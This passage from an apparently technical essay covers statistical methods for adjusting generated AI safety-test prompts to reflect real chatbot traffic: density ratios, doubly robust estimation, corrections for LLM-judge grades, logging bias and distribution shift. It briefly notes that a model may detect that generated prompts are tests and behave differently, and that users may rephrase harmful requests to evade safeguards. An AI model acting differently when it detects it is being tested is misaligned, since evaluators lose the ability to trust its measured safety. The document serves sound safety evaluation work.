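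| Question | Unweighted | Weighted on basic demographics | With volunteering, income and finer education added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in school groups | 21.0% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Took part in service organisations | 14.1% | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Talked with neighbours frequently | 46.1% | 45.8% | 40.1% |
| Voted in local elections | 75.0% | 71.7% | 68.3% |

Demographic weighting changed the estimate for school groups by only 0.3 points. Adding the extra variables changed it by more than seven points, probably because of volunteering. In Pew's survey, 51% of respondents had volunteered, compared with 25% in the government survey. Volunteers seem to be more willing to answer surveys.

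Without the extra variables, weighting, prediction and the combined method all estimated participation in school groups at between 20.5% and 20.8%. With them, all three estimates fell to between 13.1% and 13.8%. Agreement between methods therefore doesn't show that they use the right variables. The lower estimates are more plausible, but the researchers had no true value to check them against.

### Turning a classifier into weights

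For safety data, sample A is the generated prompts, sample B is the real prompts, and y indicates whether the model mishandles a prompt. A generated prompt has no literal inclusion propensity, so the developer estimates the density ratio instead.

Pool n_gen generated prompts with n_real real ones, and train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that a prompt with features x is real. In the pool, real and generated copies of x occur in the ratio n_real × p(x) to n_gen × q(x). A perfect classifier's odds, c(x)/(1 − c(x)), equal that ratio, so

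p(x)/q(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × n_gen/n_real.

This is Bayes' rule, and *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) credits its use here to Bickel and colleagues in 2009. With 10,000 generated prompts and 1,000 real ones, it gives:

| Probability that the prompt is real | Odds | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 9.1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
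| 50% | 1 | 10 |

The pool contains ten times as many generated prompts as real ones, which lowers the classifier's probability that a given prompt is real. Multiplying the odds by ten corrects for this. A prompt with a 20% probability of being real has odds of 0.25, so its weight is 2.5, meaning that prompts like it are 2.5 times as common in traffic as in the generated data. The correction cancels out if the developer divides by the sum of the weights, but it matters for capping weights or checking that they average 1.

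The formula is consistent with Chen and colleagues' warning about pooled samples. The shortcut uses 1/(1 − c(x)), which equals the odds plus one, and the added one makes the weights too similar. In the bus poll, the odds are 1/16 for riders and 1 for everyone else, the same ratio as the correct weights of 6.25 and 100. The odds give the correct ratio because every member of that reference sample counts equally. A developer who deliberately oversampled long conversations would have to weight each real prompt by its survey weight when training the classifier.

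The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than sorting most prompts correctly. If the right probability is 50% and the classifier gives 90%, the weight rises from 10 to 90. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) warns that classifiers usually have poor probability calibration and need frequent adjustment. A developer should also score each prompt with a classifier that didn't train on it, since a classifier can memorise its training examples. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025), which used logistic regression to weight synthetic texts by their resemblance to human-written plots, clipped the weights to limit extreme values.

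Weights for rare harms are harder to estimate. If a certain harmful request makes up 0.05% of traffic, a sample of 1,000 real prompts has a 61% chance of containing none. With no real examples of this harm, the classifier would give generated prompts about it weights near zero. Weights for such requests are better based on counts from a much larger log, even if the log supplies only totals.

### When the classifier is too good

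If a classifier separates real prompts from generated ones perfectly, it assigns every generated prompt a near-zero probability of being real, so every generated prompt gets a near-zero weight. The differences between these weights are mostly noise.

Suppose the classifier gives 9,990 of the 10,000 generated prompts a 0.01% probability of being real and the other ten a probability of 50%. The weights are 0.001 and 10, and Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 12. Dividing by the sum of the weights would still produce a normal-looking failure rate, based almost entirely on ten prompts. The average weight is a better warning sign than the failure rate, because correct density ratios would average 1 if the generated prompts covered all of traffic. These weights average 0.011, which suggests that the generated prompts cover about 1% of traffic.

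*Beyond IPS* (2026), which uses the same technique to evaluate advertising systems, describes how a confident classifier produces a few enormous weights. It also warns that the effective sample size is a reliable check on overlap only if the classifier's inputs preserve the relevant differences and its probabilities are accurate.

If the classifier separates real prompts from generated ones perfectly, users may be sending things the generator never writes, in which case the developer needs new prompts. The classifier may also be relying on a trivial cue. If every generated prompt ends with a full stop and most real ones don't, a classifier that reads the full text can use that difference alone. The developer can add or remove the full stop and run the model on both versions. If the replies are equally safe, the developer can leave punctuation out of the classifier's input. Restricting the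 input to topic, language, length and signs of intent makes the weights more stable, but they then won't correct for any other difference that affects failures.

Another option is to learn the weights directly. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a method that, applied to generated prompts, would choose the weighting function β(x) that minimises

(average of β(x)² over generated prompts) − 2 × (average of β(x) over real prompts).

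When the overlap condition holds, the average of β(x) over real traffic equals the average of β(x) × p(x)/q(x) over generated data. The expression therefore differs only by a constant from the average squared gap between β(x) and the density ratio p(x)/q(x). Minimising it brings the weights close to that ratio. This avoids dividing one estimated probability by another, which can turn a small error into a huge weight.

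### Predicting outcomes instead of weighting

Mass imputation predicts the missing answers in the reference sample instead of weighting the large volunteer sample. In *Combining Non-probability and Probability Survey Samples Through Mass Imputation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) train a model on the volunteers to predict the answer y from the characteristics x, then average its predictions over the reference sample. For the bus poll, the official would predict 70% opposition among the 100 riders in the random sample and 40% among the other 400 people in it, which again gives 46%.

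The developer would use the generated data to fit m(x), the predicted chance that the model mishandles a prompt with features x. The estimated failure rate is the average of m(x) over the real prompts. This method requires that m(x) be accurate and that real and generated prompts with the same features have the same failure rate.

Prediction is often more stable than weighting because no single respondent can dominate the result. In one simulation, Kim and colleagues deliberately fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. With 500 people in each sample, mass imputation had slightly more bias than inverse-propensity weighting, but its mean squared error was about 40% lower. But as with MRP, every type of failure and every new version of the chatbot needs its own model.

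*Double Robust Mass-Imputation with Matching Estimators* (Kalay, 2021) fills in missing outcomes by matching. Applied to prompts, the method would match each real prompt to the generated prompts with the most similar inclusion propensity and predicted failure rate, then average the observed outcomes of those generated prompts. In Kalay's simulations, matching beat the standard combined method when the relationships were nonlinear.

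The size of the reference sample limits what either approach can achieve. Kim and colleagues used the same Pew interviews to estimate participation in school groups, with both the full health survey and random subsets of it as reference samples.

| People in the reference sample | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 441,456 | 20.0% | 0.5 points |
| 8,000 | 20.3% | 0.7 points |
| 800 | 21.0% | 1.5 points |

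The researchers suggest the smallest sample may give inconsistent estimates, but a one-point change is well within its standard error. The reference sample of 800 people contributes 86% of the variance, so adding volunteers would hardly reduce it. For the same reason, a developer with a few hundred real prompts gains little from generating another 10,000 synthetic ones.

### Combining weights and predictions

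The doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

estimate = (average of m(x) over real prompts) + (average of w(x) × (y − m(x)) over generated prompts).

Here w(x) is the estimated density ratio. If the predictions are too low for the kinds of prompts users send, the second term is positive and raises the estimate.

One correct model is enough. Let h(x) be the true chance that the model mishandles x, and let w*(x) = p(x)/q(x) be the correct weight. Averaged over many samples, the estimator's error is

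(average of m(x) over traffic) + (average of w(x)(h(x) − m(x)) over generated data) − (average of h(x) over traffic).

With overlap, any average over traffic equals the average over generated data after multiplying by w*(x). Applying this to the terms in m(x) and h(x) gives

error = average over generated data of (w(x) − w*(x)) × (h(x) − m(x)).

If the weights are right, the first factor is zero everywhere. If the predictions are right, the second is.

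Suppose the generated data are half ordinary and half borderline prompts, while traffic is 90% ordinary and 10% borderline. The model mishandles 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of borderline ones, so its true failure rate on traffic is 2.9%. The correct weights are 1.8 for ordinary prompts and 0.2 for borderline ones. The table shows the effect of instead using weights of 1.4 and 0.6, or predicting failure rates of 5% and 10%.

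| Weights | Predictions | Weighting alone | Prediction alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 6.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |

When both models are wrong, the combination can be worse than one of them alone. But their errors are multiplied together, so two models that are only slightly wrong can still give a good estimate.

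Chen and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. Leaving an important variable out of the inclusion model gave inverse-propensity weighting a bias of about 24.5%, and leaving it out of the prediction model gave prediction a similar bias. The doubly robust estimate stayed within 0.2% of the true value in both cases. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the case where both models are wrong. Tigre and Souto (2026) did so in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, and the doubly robust method failed. They also found that a good estimate can come with a misleading margin of error. When only the prediction model was right, 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

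Generated prompts create a similar problem. Translation can put one idea in dozens of HaloGuard's records, and treating those records as independent would make the margin of error too small.

### Running the model on real prompts

Tigre and Souto study companies that use language models to simulate customers. These simulations can represent the wrong mix of customers, and they can give answers that real customers wouldn't. Weighting can fix only the mix. Safety tests don't have the second problem, because the chatbot's reply is what the developer wants to study.

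The developer can also run the chatbot on the reference prompts instead of predicting the outcomes. If 5,000 real prompts are a random sample of traffic and someone can grade every reply reliably, the share of bad replies estimates the failure rate. This estimate needs no weights or generated data.

Generated prompts are still useful when requests are too rare to appear among the 5,000 sampled prompts, or when privacy rules let the developer keep a prompt's features but not its text. Otherwise, trusted grades are often scarcer than prompts. A language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that expert ratings remain the standard in fields such as safety assessment.

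### Correcting cheap grades

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap grades with a few trusted ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023 and cites a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. The estimate is

(average cheap grade over all replies) + (average of trusted grade minus cheap grade over the replies that have both).

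This is the doubly robust formula with the cheap grade in place of m(x) and every weight equal to 1. If people grade a random subset of the same replies, those weights are correct by design, so errors in the cheap grades make the estimate less precise but never bias it.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides real error rates for an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini. People labelled 112 of 200 replies (56%) unsafe. The judge missed 13 of those and wrongly flagged one safe reply, so it flagged 100 (50%), and the correction is +6 points. If the 200 were a random subset of 10,000 replies and the judge flagged 48% of the whole set, the corrected estimate would be 54%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and about 690 would be needed to match the corrected estimate's standard error.

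A less accurate judge helps less. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time about which of two chatbot replies was better. PPI++, a refined version of the method, reduces the influence of the judge's grades when they are uninformative.

The right correction depends on the share of unsafe replies. If the judge above had the same error rates on traffic where only 5% of replies were unsafe, it would flag about 5.5%. The correction would then be −0.5 points, because false alarms would outnumber misses. Adding the old +6 points would give 11.5%, more than twice the true rate. A correction calculated from grades on generated prompts therefore can't be applied directly to real traffic. The developer has to either weight the grades, as in the doubly robust estimator, or assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the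 same and use the Rogan–Gladen formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers that assumption realistic when the judge and its instructions don't change. The assumption still needs checking, because ToxicChat's error rates gave implausible results on other chat logs.

Developers sometimes only need to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to estimate a judge's error rates, then sets a stricter limit on the share of replies the judge flags. For example, a developer might want to show that fewer than 10% of replies are unsafe, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model. Given the error rates from the 200 replies, the judge would have to flag fewer than about 8% of 10,000 replies. Most of that safety margin comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, since the judge made only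 one false alarm among 88 safe replies. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods were better at recognising models that met the limit, but their own method shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

Human grading can also miss rare failures. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten replies that annotators had labelled harmful after an automatic judge confidently passed them. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. If one reply in 2,000 were a failure of this kind, a random sample of 200 human grades would have a 90% chance of containing none, and the correction would usually be too small. Two-phase sampling, with extra human grades for replies that seem likely to be harmful, would make better use of the grades. The same paper reweights part of its audit this way, counting refusals as 94.5% of one group of replies and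 substantive answers as 5.5%, to match their shares in the full pool.

### Tests on safety data

No published study appears to have used inclusion propensities, classifier-based density ratios or a doubly robust estimator to adjust generated safety prompts to match live traffic. The prevalence adjustment in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* is closer to post-stratification.

Guerdan and colleagues come closest with the doubly robust estimator. They used DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people had rated for harmfulness from 1 to 4. They treated conversations with a single type of harm as the available sample and more complex ones with several types as the target. They also varied the mix of raters and simulated dropout among them. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average rating across all the conditions they tested.

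| Method | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 0% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 7% |
| PPI++ | 1% |
| Doubly robust, with weights built from separate estimates | 32% |
| Doubly robust, with weights learned directly | 86% |

Directly learned weights did much better but still fell short of 95%. The experiment was also easier than real deployment, because the researchers created the mismatch themselves and knew the right answer. It used real conversations, so it doesn't show whether weights can make generated prompts behave like real ones.

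*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies density ratios to replies instead of prompts. The researchers altered a model so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted those replies to estimate how often the original model would give them. Both versions assign a probability to every reply, so the ratio can be calculated without training a classifier. The paper uses a fixed set of prompts and leaves estimating failure rates over realistic user prompts to future work.

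## When weighting cannot remove the bias

Weighting and prediction both require generated prompts to meet two conditions. The first, called overlap, is that every kind of real prompt appears among them. The second, which statisticians call ignorability, is that the model mishandles generated and real prompts equally often within a group. Generated safety data can violate both conditions, and traffic can change after a developer has measured it.

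### Prompts the generator never writes

Suppose a developer generates only single questions, each in one language. Real users also hold thirty-turn conversations, switch between Hindi and English mid-sentence, and ask the model to use software tools to work through a folder of files. For those inputs q(x) is zero, so the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is undefined and the synthetic data contains no such prompts to weight.

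If a share m of traffic is missing from the generated data, then

true failure rate = (1 − m) × (failure rate on covered traffic) + m × (failure rate on missing traffic).

Even perfect weights recover only the failure rate on traffic that the synthetic prompts cover. If the prompts miss 5% of traffic, and the model fails on 10% of that traffic and 0.2% of the rest, the true failure rate is 0.69%. The weighted estimate stays at 0.2% however many prompts the developer generates. A prediction model fitted only to short conversations can produce an estimate for a thirty-turn conversation, but only by extrapolating. Chen and colleagues say that their overlap assumption fails when some units can never enter the sample, but they don't pursue the problem.

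Coarse groups can hide gaps in the synthetic data. If the developer weights on "one turn" and "more than one turn", the second group may contain only two-turn synthetic conversations. The weights then look moderate and the effective sample size looks adequate, even though two-turn conversations are being used to represent thirty-turn ones.

Simulated users can differ from real ones even when the topics match. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* tested 24 simulators that played the user, with goals taken from real WildChat conversations. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro largely failed to reproduce the terse messages and blunt commands of real users, and it added greetings, thanks and farewells that real users seldom write. A simple classifier distinguished real from simulated behaviour with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator.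 A simulator may still write terse messages occasionally, but if it does so in only one of 5,000 conversations, weighting has to use that one conversation to represent every terse user.

### Same group, different behaviour

Ignorability fails when generated and real prompts differ in a way that affects the model's reply but that the weighting variables do not capture. For example, real prompts may hide a harmful purpose or follow a page of pasted text, and the model may detect that generated prompts are tests.

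With correct group shares, the error is

estimated rate − true rate = sum over groups of P_g × (failure rate on generated prompts in g − failure rate on real prompts in g).

Large groups matter most in this sum. In the earlier example with four groups of prompts, ordinary requests made up 98% of traffic and the model failed on 0.1% of the generated ones. If it failed on 0.2% of the real ones, the overall rate would be 0.335% instead of 0.237%. A developer can look for such a difference by running the model on real prompts, but to have an 80% chance of detecting this one, they would need to grade about 23,500 replies to real prompts and as many to generated ones.

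Finer groups make ignorability more plausible but overlap less so, because many real combinations of features will have no generated counterpart.

### Large logs with a small bias

A chatbot company could instead use its own logs, which contain an enormous number of real prompts. Opt-outs, deletions and bans still determine which conversations remain, however. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an identity for the resulting error.

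Let N be the number of conversations in the whole population, n the number in the logs, and f = n/N the share that the logs cover. For each conversation, R is 1 if the logs include it and 0 if they don't, and y is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't. Then

failure rate in the logs − true failure rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between R and y across all N conversations. It is positive if failures are more likely than other conversations to enter the logs. The middle term measures how much of the population is missing, and σ, the standard deviation of y in the population, measures how much conversations differ in y.

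The difference between the two rates equals the covariance of R and y, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, σ and √(f(1 − f)), so dividing it by f gives the formula. The identity therefore holds for any set of logs, however the conversations got into them, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

Setting the squared error equal to that of a random sample gives an effective sample size that counts bias as well as noise, unlike Kish's:

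effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

Suppose a company has a million logs from a billion conversations, and ρ is 0.001. Then f is also 0.001, and the effective sample size is about 1,000, so the million logs are about as informative as 1,000 conversations drawn at random.

Even a correlation of 0.001 can substantially change which conversations are logged. If the model's true failure rate is 1%, this correlation makes failures about 1.3 times as likely as other conversations to enter the logs. The failure rate in the logs is then 1.31%, with a conventional 95% interval of 1.29% to 1.34%. If a harm occurs in 0.05% of conversations, the same correlation makes harmful conversations 2.4 times as likely to enter, and they make up 0.12% of the logs.

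Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large election survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be about as informative as a random sample of 400.

Weighting changes the identity to

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ,

where ρ_w is the correlation between y and the weight each conversation receives (zero if it isn't in the logs), and CV is the standard deviation of the weights in the logs divided by their mean. Weighting usually aims to shrink the correlation, but uneven weights enlarge the middle term. If CV is 1 in the million-log example, the correlation has to fall by 29% before weighting improves the estimate at all.

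The company can't calculate ρ from its logs, because R is 1 for every conversation in them. It needs an outside benchmark or a random sample from the full population. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which users rated every response, as such a benchmark. They sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then analyzed the sample as if it were random. Adding labels didn't remove the moderate bias this caused, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove this bias either, because the human labels used to correct the automated grades come from the same skewed sample.

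User ratings are an extreme case, because people often rate an answer when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% based on feedback and 83% after correction. If the corrected figure is right, dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones.

Meng's identity doesn't apply directly to generated prompts, which have no R because they were never part of the population. Their error depends on the two failures described above and can't be inferred from a small ρ in the logs.

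### Surveys of vaccination

Official counts of Covid-19 vaccinations gave statisticians a rare chance to measure this kind of error. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three US surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Main weighting variables | Error by mid-May 2021 |
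|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, party | 4.2 points |

Even after weighting, the two large surveys overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose. In April, the Facebook survey was as informative about vaccination as a random sample of fewer than 10 people, although its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. By contrast, the Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

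The Facebook survey didn't weight on education. Adults with at most a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample in March, compared with 39% of the population. The lack of education weighting can't fully explain the bias, because Household Pulse weighted on education and race, matched the population on education, and was still far off. Presumably the people who answered were more likely to be vaccinated than others of the same education and race. Bradley and colleagues suggest political party and rural residence as possible reasons, and neither survey weighted on them.

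Reweighting one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender increased its error by one point, to an overestimate of two points. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from recruitment. Ipsos had invited people by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to those without internet access.

A biased sample can get trends wrong too. The two large surveys overestimated vaccination by a few percentage points in January and by 17 and 14 points in May, so they exaggerated how fast it was rising. A developer could make the same mistake by relying on month-to-month changes in a failure rate from the logs, even while doubting the rate itself.

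Studies from other countries found similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 responses, and 14% for a survey of 2,700 people. But small surveys can also be badly wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official rate, and 29 missed it by more than sampling error could explain. The median error was 9.8 points.

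### Traffic that changes

Correct weights can go out of date as user traffic changes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided about a year of WildChat prompts into 12 periods and compared them using MAUVE, a similarity score on which 1 means identical distributions. Random subsets scored 0.96 against each other, while earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54. In a small sample, later prompts were longer and contained more explicit formatting instructions.

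They also trained small models on prompts from different periods. On later prompts, models trained only on earlier ones lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% against models whose training data included the later period. The gap between groups of users was far larger, with 88% losses and 2% wins. Heavy users who sent the same template repeatedly may explain part of that gap, because a model trained on a group's templates has an advantage when the test repeats them.

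Some drift comes from the model itself, because inputs include its earlier replies. A new model therefore changes p(x) even if users open their conversations in the same way. Users also learn which prompts work. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly gave 1,893 people one of three versions of an image generator and asked them to reproduce a picture, without telling them which version they had. People with the newer model, DALL-E 3, made closer copies than those with DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only about half of that improvement, and the rest came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

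The deployment distribution should therefore carry the model's name:

failure rate of model M = sum over inputs of p_M(x) × h_M(x).

Running a new model on old traffic combines the old p with the new h. Suppose that, out of every million prompts, 900 use one kind of disguise for a harmful request and 100 use another. A new safeguard reduces the model's failure rate to 1% on the first kind but leaves it at 20% on the second. On the old traffic, the model would fail on 29 prompts per million. If half the people using the first disguise switched to the second, the model would fail on about 115 prompts per million.

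Some of those people might give up instead, which would make estimates from the old traffic too pessimistic. Others might send five rephrased requests where they once sent one, which would raise the number of harmful messages without adding any harmful users. Ordinary users adapt too. A nurse whose question the model wrongly refused may mention being a nurse next time, which makes the question look more like a common pretext. The image experiment shows that people adapt within minutes, but its participants were cooperating with the model, so it can't show how quickly people find ways around a safeguard.

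### Finding and filling the gaps

A developer can check overlap by comparing each real prompt's distance to the closest generated prompt with its distance to the closest other real prompt. Real prompts that are close to other real ones but far from every generated one suggest that the generated data is missing a type of prompt. The developer should also count combinations of features, because a dataset can contain Spanish prompts and long conversations but no long conversations in Spanish.

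How close synthetic data looks to real traffic depends on what the comparison measures. When *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* compared raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users because the words and subjects overlapped. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that reading examples one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across a whole collection. A check also can't find rare types of conversation that the reference sample lacks.

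Once the developer has found a gap, real prompts from that gap can guide the generation of new ones. Ren and colleagues automate this with a method that represents each real text as a point in space and initially gives every point the same uncertainty. The method picks the most uncertain text and its nearest neighbours. A language model then lists their style and content and writes new texts with those attributes. The method lowers the uncertainty of the texts it used and of similar ones, and repeats the process until it has explored every region of the real data. Finally, it weights the new texts so that their average position matches that of the real ones.

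Generators often fail to imitate the examples they see. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling the simulator to be terse and showing it real messages changed the summary statistics, but a classifier could still separate real sessions from simulated ones with a score of at least 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. Changing the simulator's internal parameters closed the remaining gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that a prompt that makes some behaviours more humanlike can make others less so. It recommends testing an improved simulator on people and tasks that were not used to improve it.

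Mixing generators also helps a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence from real users by about 8% on coding tasks and less than 2% on writing tasks, compared with using the better model alone. A small model trained on real WildChat users came closest to real users on writing tasks, though its training data overlapped with the test data.

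New prompts restore overlap only for the types the developer has found. They also change q(x), so the developer has to recalculate the weights. The model may still behave differently on the new prompts than on the real prompts they were based on.

### Putting bounds on what remains

A developer who can't rule out these errors can calculate how much they would matter. Let r be the number of times as often the model fails on real prompts as on generated ones in the same groups. Then

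true rate = (1 − m) × r × (weighted estimate) + m × (failure rate on missing traffic).

The table starts from a weighted estimate of 0.24%.

| Failures on real prompts, relative to generated ones | Missing traffic | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | None | 0.24% |
| Between half and twice as common | None | 0.12% to 0.48% |
| Equally common | 2%, with a failure rate of up to 5% | 0.24% to 0.34% |
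| Between half and twice as common | 2%, with a failure rate of up to 5% | 0.12% to 0.57% |
| Between half and twice as common | 2%, with any failure rate | 0.12% to 2.47% |

As the last row shows, if even 2% of traffic is missing and the developer assumes nothing about it, the range becomes too wide for most decisions. It is sometimes easier to start from the highest true failure rate the developer can accept. If that limit is 0.5% and no traffic is missing, failures would have to be more than 2.1 times as common on real prompts as on generated ones for the true rate to exceed it.

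For real logs, the developer can instead try different assumptions about how likely failures are to be recorded compared with other conversations. A failure rate of 1.31% in the logs would mean a true rate of about 0.66% if failures were twice as likely to be recorded, and about 2.6% if they were half as likely.

These ranges depend on the limits used to calculate them, which the generated data can't supply. Bradley and colleagues had a similar problem with their benchmark, because reports of vaccinations reached the CDC late. They repeated their analysis assuming the CDC's figures were wrong by 5% and by 10%, based on how much the CDC had revised earlier counts. Meng suggests using correlations from past studies in which the truth later became known. A developer could similarly set limits using the differences between earlier weighted estimates and the failure rates later observed in deployment,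 though a new model or group of users can produce a larger difference than any of those.

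## Using weights in training

The weights that correct a test result can also be applied to training examples, so that a model trained on generated prompts learns as if it had seen real traffic. This is less reliable than correcting a test, because a large neural network can learn nearly the same behavior with or without weights, whereas weights always change a test average. Whether training data should match traffic at all is also debatable.

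### The importance-weighted loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce a loss ℓ(θ; x), which measures how badly the model does on example x. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the desired reply. Training on generated data minimises the sum of q(x) × ℓ(θ; x), but a developer who cares about average performance in deployment wants to minimise the same sum with p(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) connects the two:

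sum of p(x) × ℓ(θ; x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × ℓ(θ; x).

The right-hand side is an average over generated data, with each loss multiplied by the density ratio. The developer can therefore train on n generated examples by minimising

(1/n) × sum of w_i × ℓ(θ; x_i), where w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i).

On average, this importance-weighted loss equals the loss on real traffic if the generated data cover everything in that traffic and the desired replies are correct. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as maximum likelihood estimation for the training data's own distribution.

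The alternative to weighting is resampling, in which the developer draws training examples with probability proportional to w_i and then treats them all equally. Both methods have the same expected loss, but they behave differently because training proceeds in small steps, each based on a few examples.

In the earlier dataset, 1% of generated conversations are long, compared with 20% of real ones. With weighting, a long conversation comes up in one draw out of 100 and moves the parameters 20 times as far as it otherwise would, whereas with resampling it comes up in one draw out of five and moves them a normal distance. The average step is the same, but the steps vary much more with weighting. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that if a group makes up a fraction *a* of the population and *f* of the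 sample, its contribution to the mean squared step is *a*/*f* times as large with weighting as with resampling. That ratio is the group's weight, which is 20 for long conversations here.

An and colleagues also show how this can ruin training, using a toy problem in which a single parameter has a good solution at 1 and a worse one at −1. The group that favours the good solution makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample, so its examples have a weight of 6. At the learning rate they used, each step on one of those examples overshot the good solution and landed twice as far away on the other side. Weighted training started at 1.1 and moved to −1 within a few steps, while resampled training stayed near 1. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives the same explanation for why oversampling rare classes is more stable than weighting them.

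If resampling has to make the 100 long conversations fill 20% of 10,000 training examples, each appears about 20 times, and the model may memorise them. Using each one only once would mean discarding all but 400 of the short conversations to keep the same 20% share. Generating more long conversations avoids both problems.

Xie and colleagues introduced Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR) in 2023 to select language-model data from a large collection so that it resembles a smaller target collection. DSIR counts words and pairs of adjacent words in both collections, uses the counts to estimate how probable each document would be in either one, and samples documents according to the ratio of the two probabilities. With real prompts as the target, it could select generated prompts that are worded like real traffic. Word counts would reveal a missing topic, but they might not distinguish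 an innocent question from a politely worded attack.

### When weights stop working

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the predictions.

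Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When they discarded some of one animal's pictures, the network predicted the other animal more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct the imbalance.

When a simple model can't get every example right, it will fit the high-weight examples at the expense of the low-weight ones. A network with enough parameters can fit them all, so the weights may make little difference to the final result. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, and the weights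 affect only how quickly it gets there. If no straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights do change the final result.

Repeating examples fails for the same reason, because a second copy of a picture doesn't move the boundary. So although resampling by duplication is steadier than weighting, its effect can also fade. Adding new examples or removing old ones can move the boundary permanently.

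Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the usual loss function rather than the size of the network. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the right answer. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the loss for a large margin is about e^(−m), and

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

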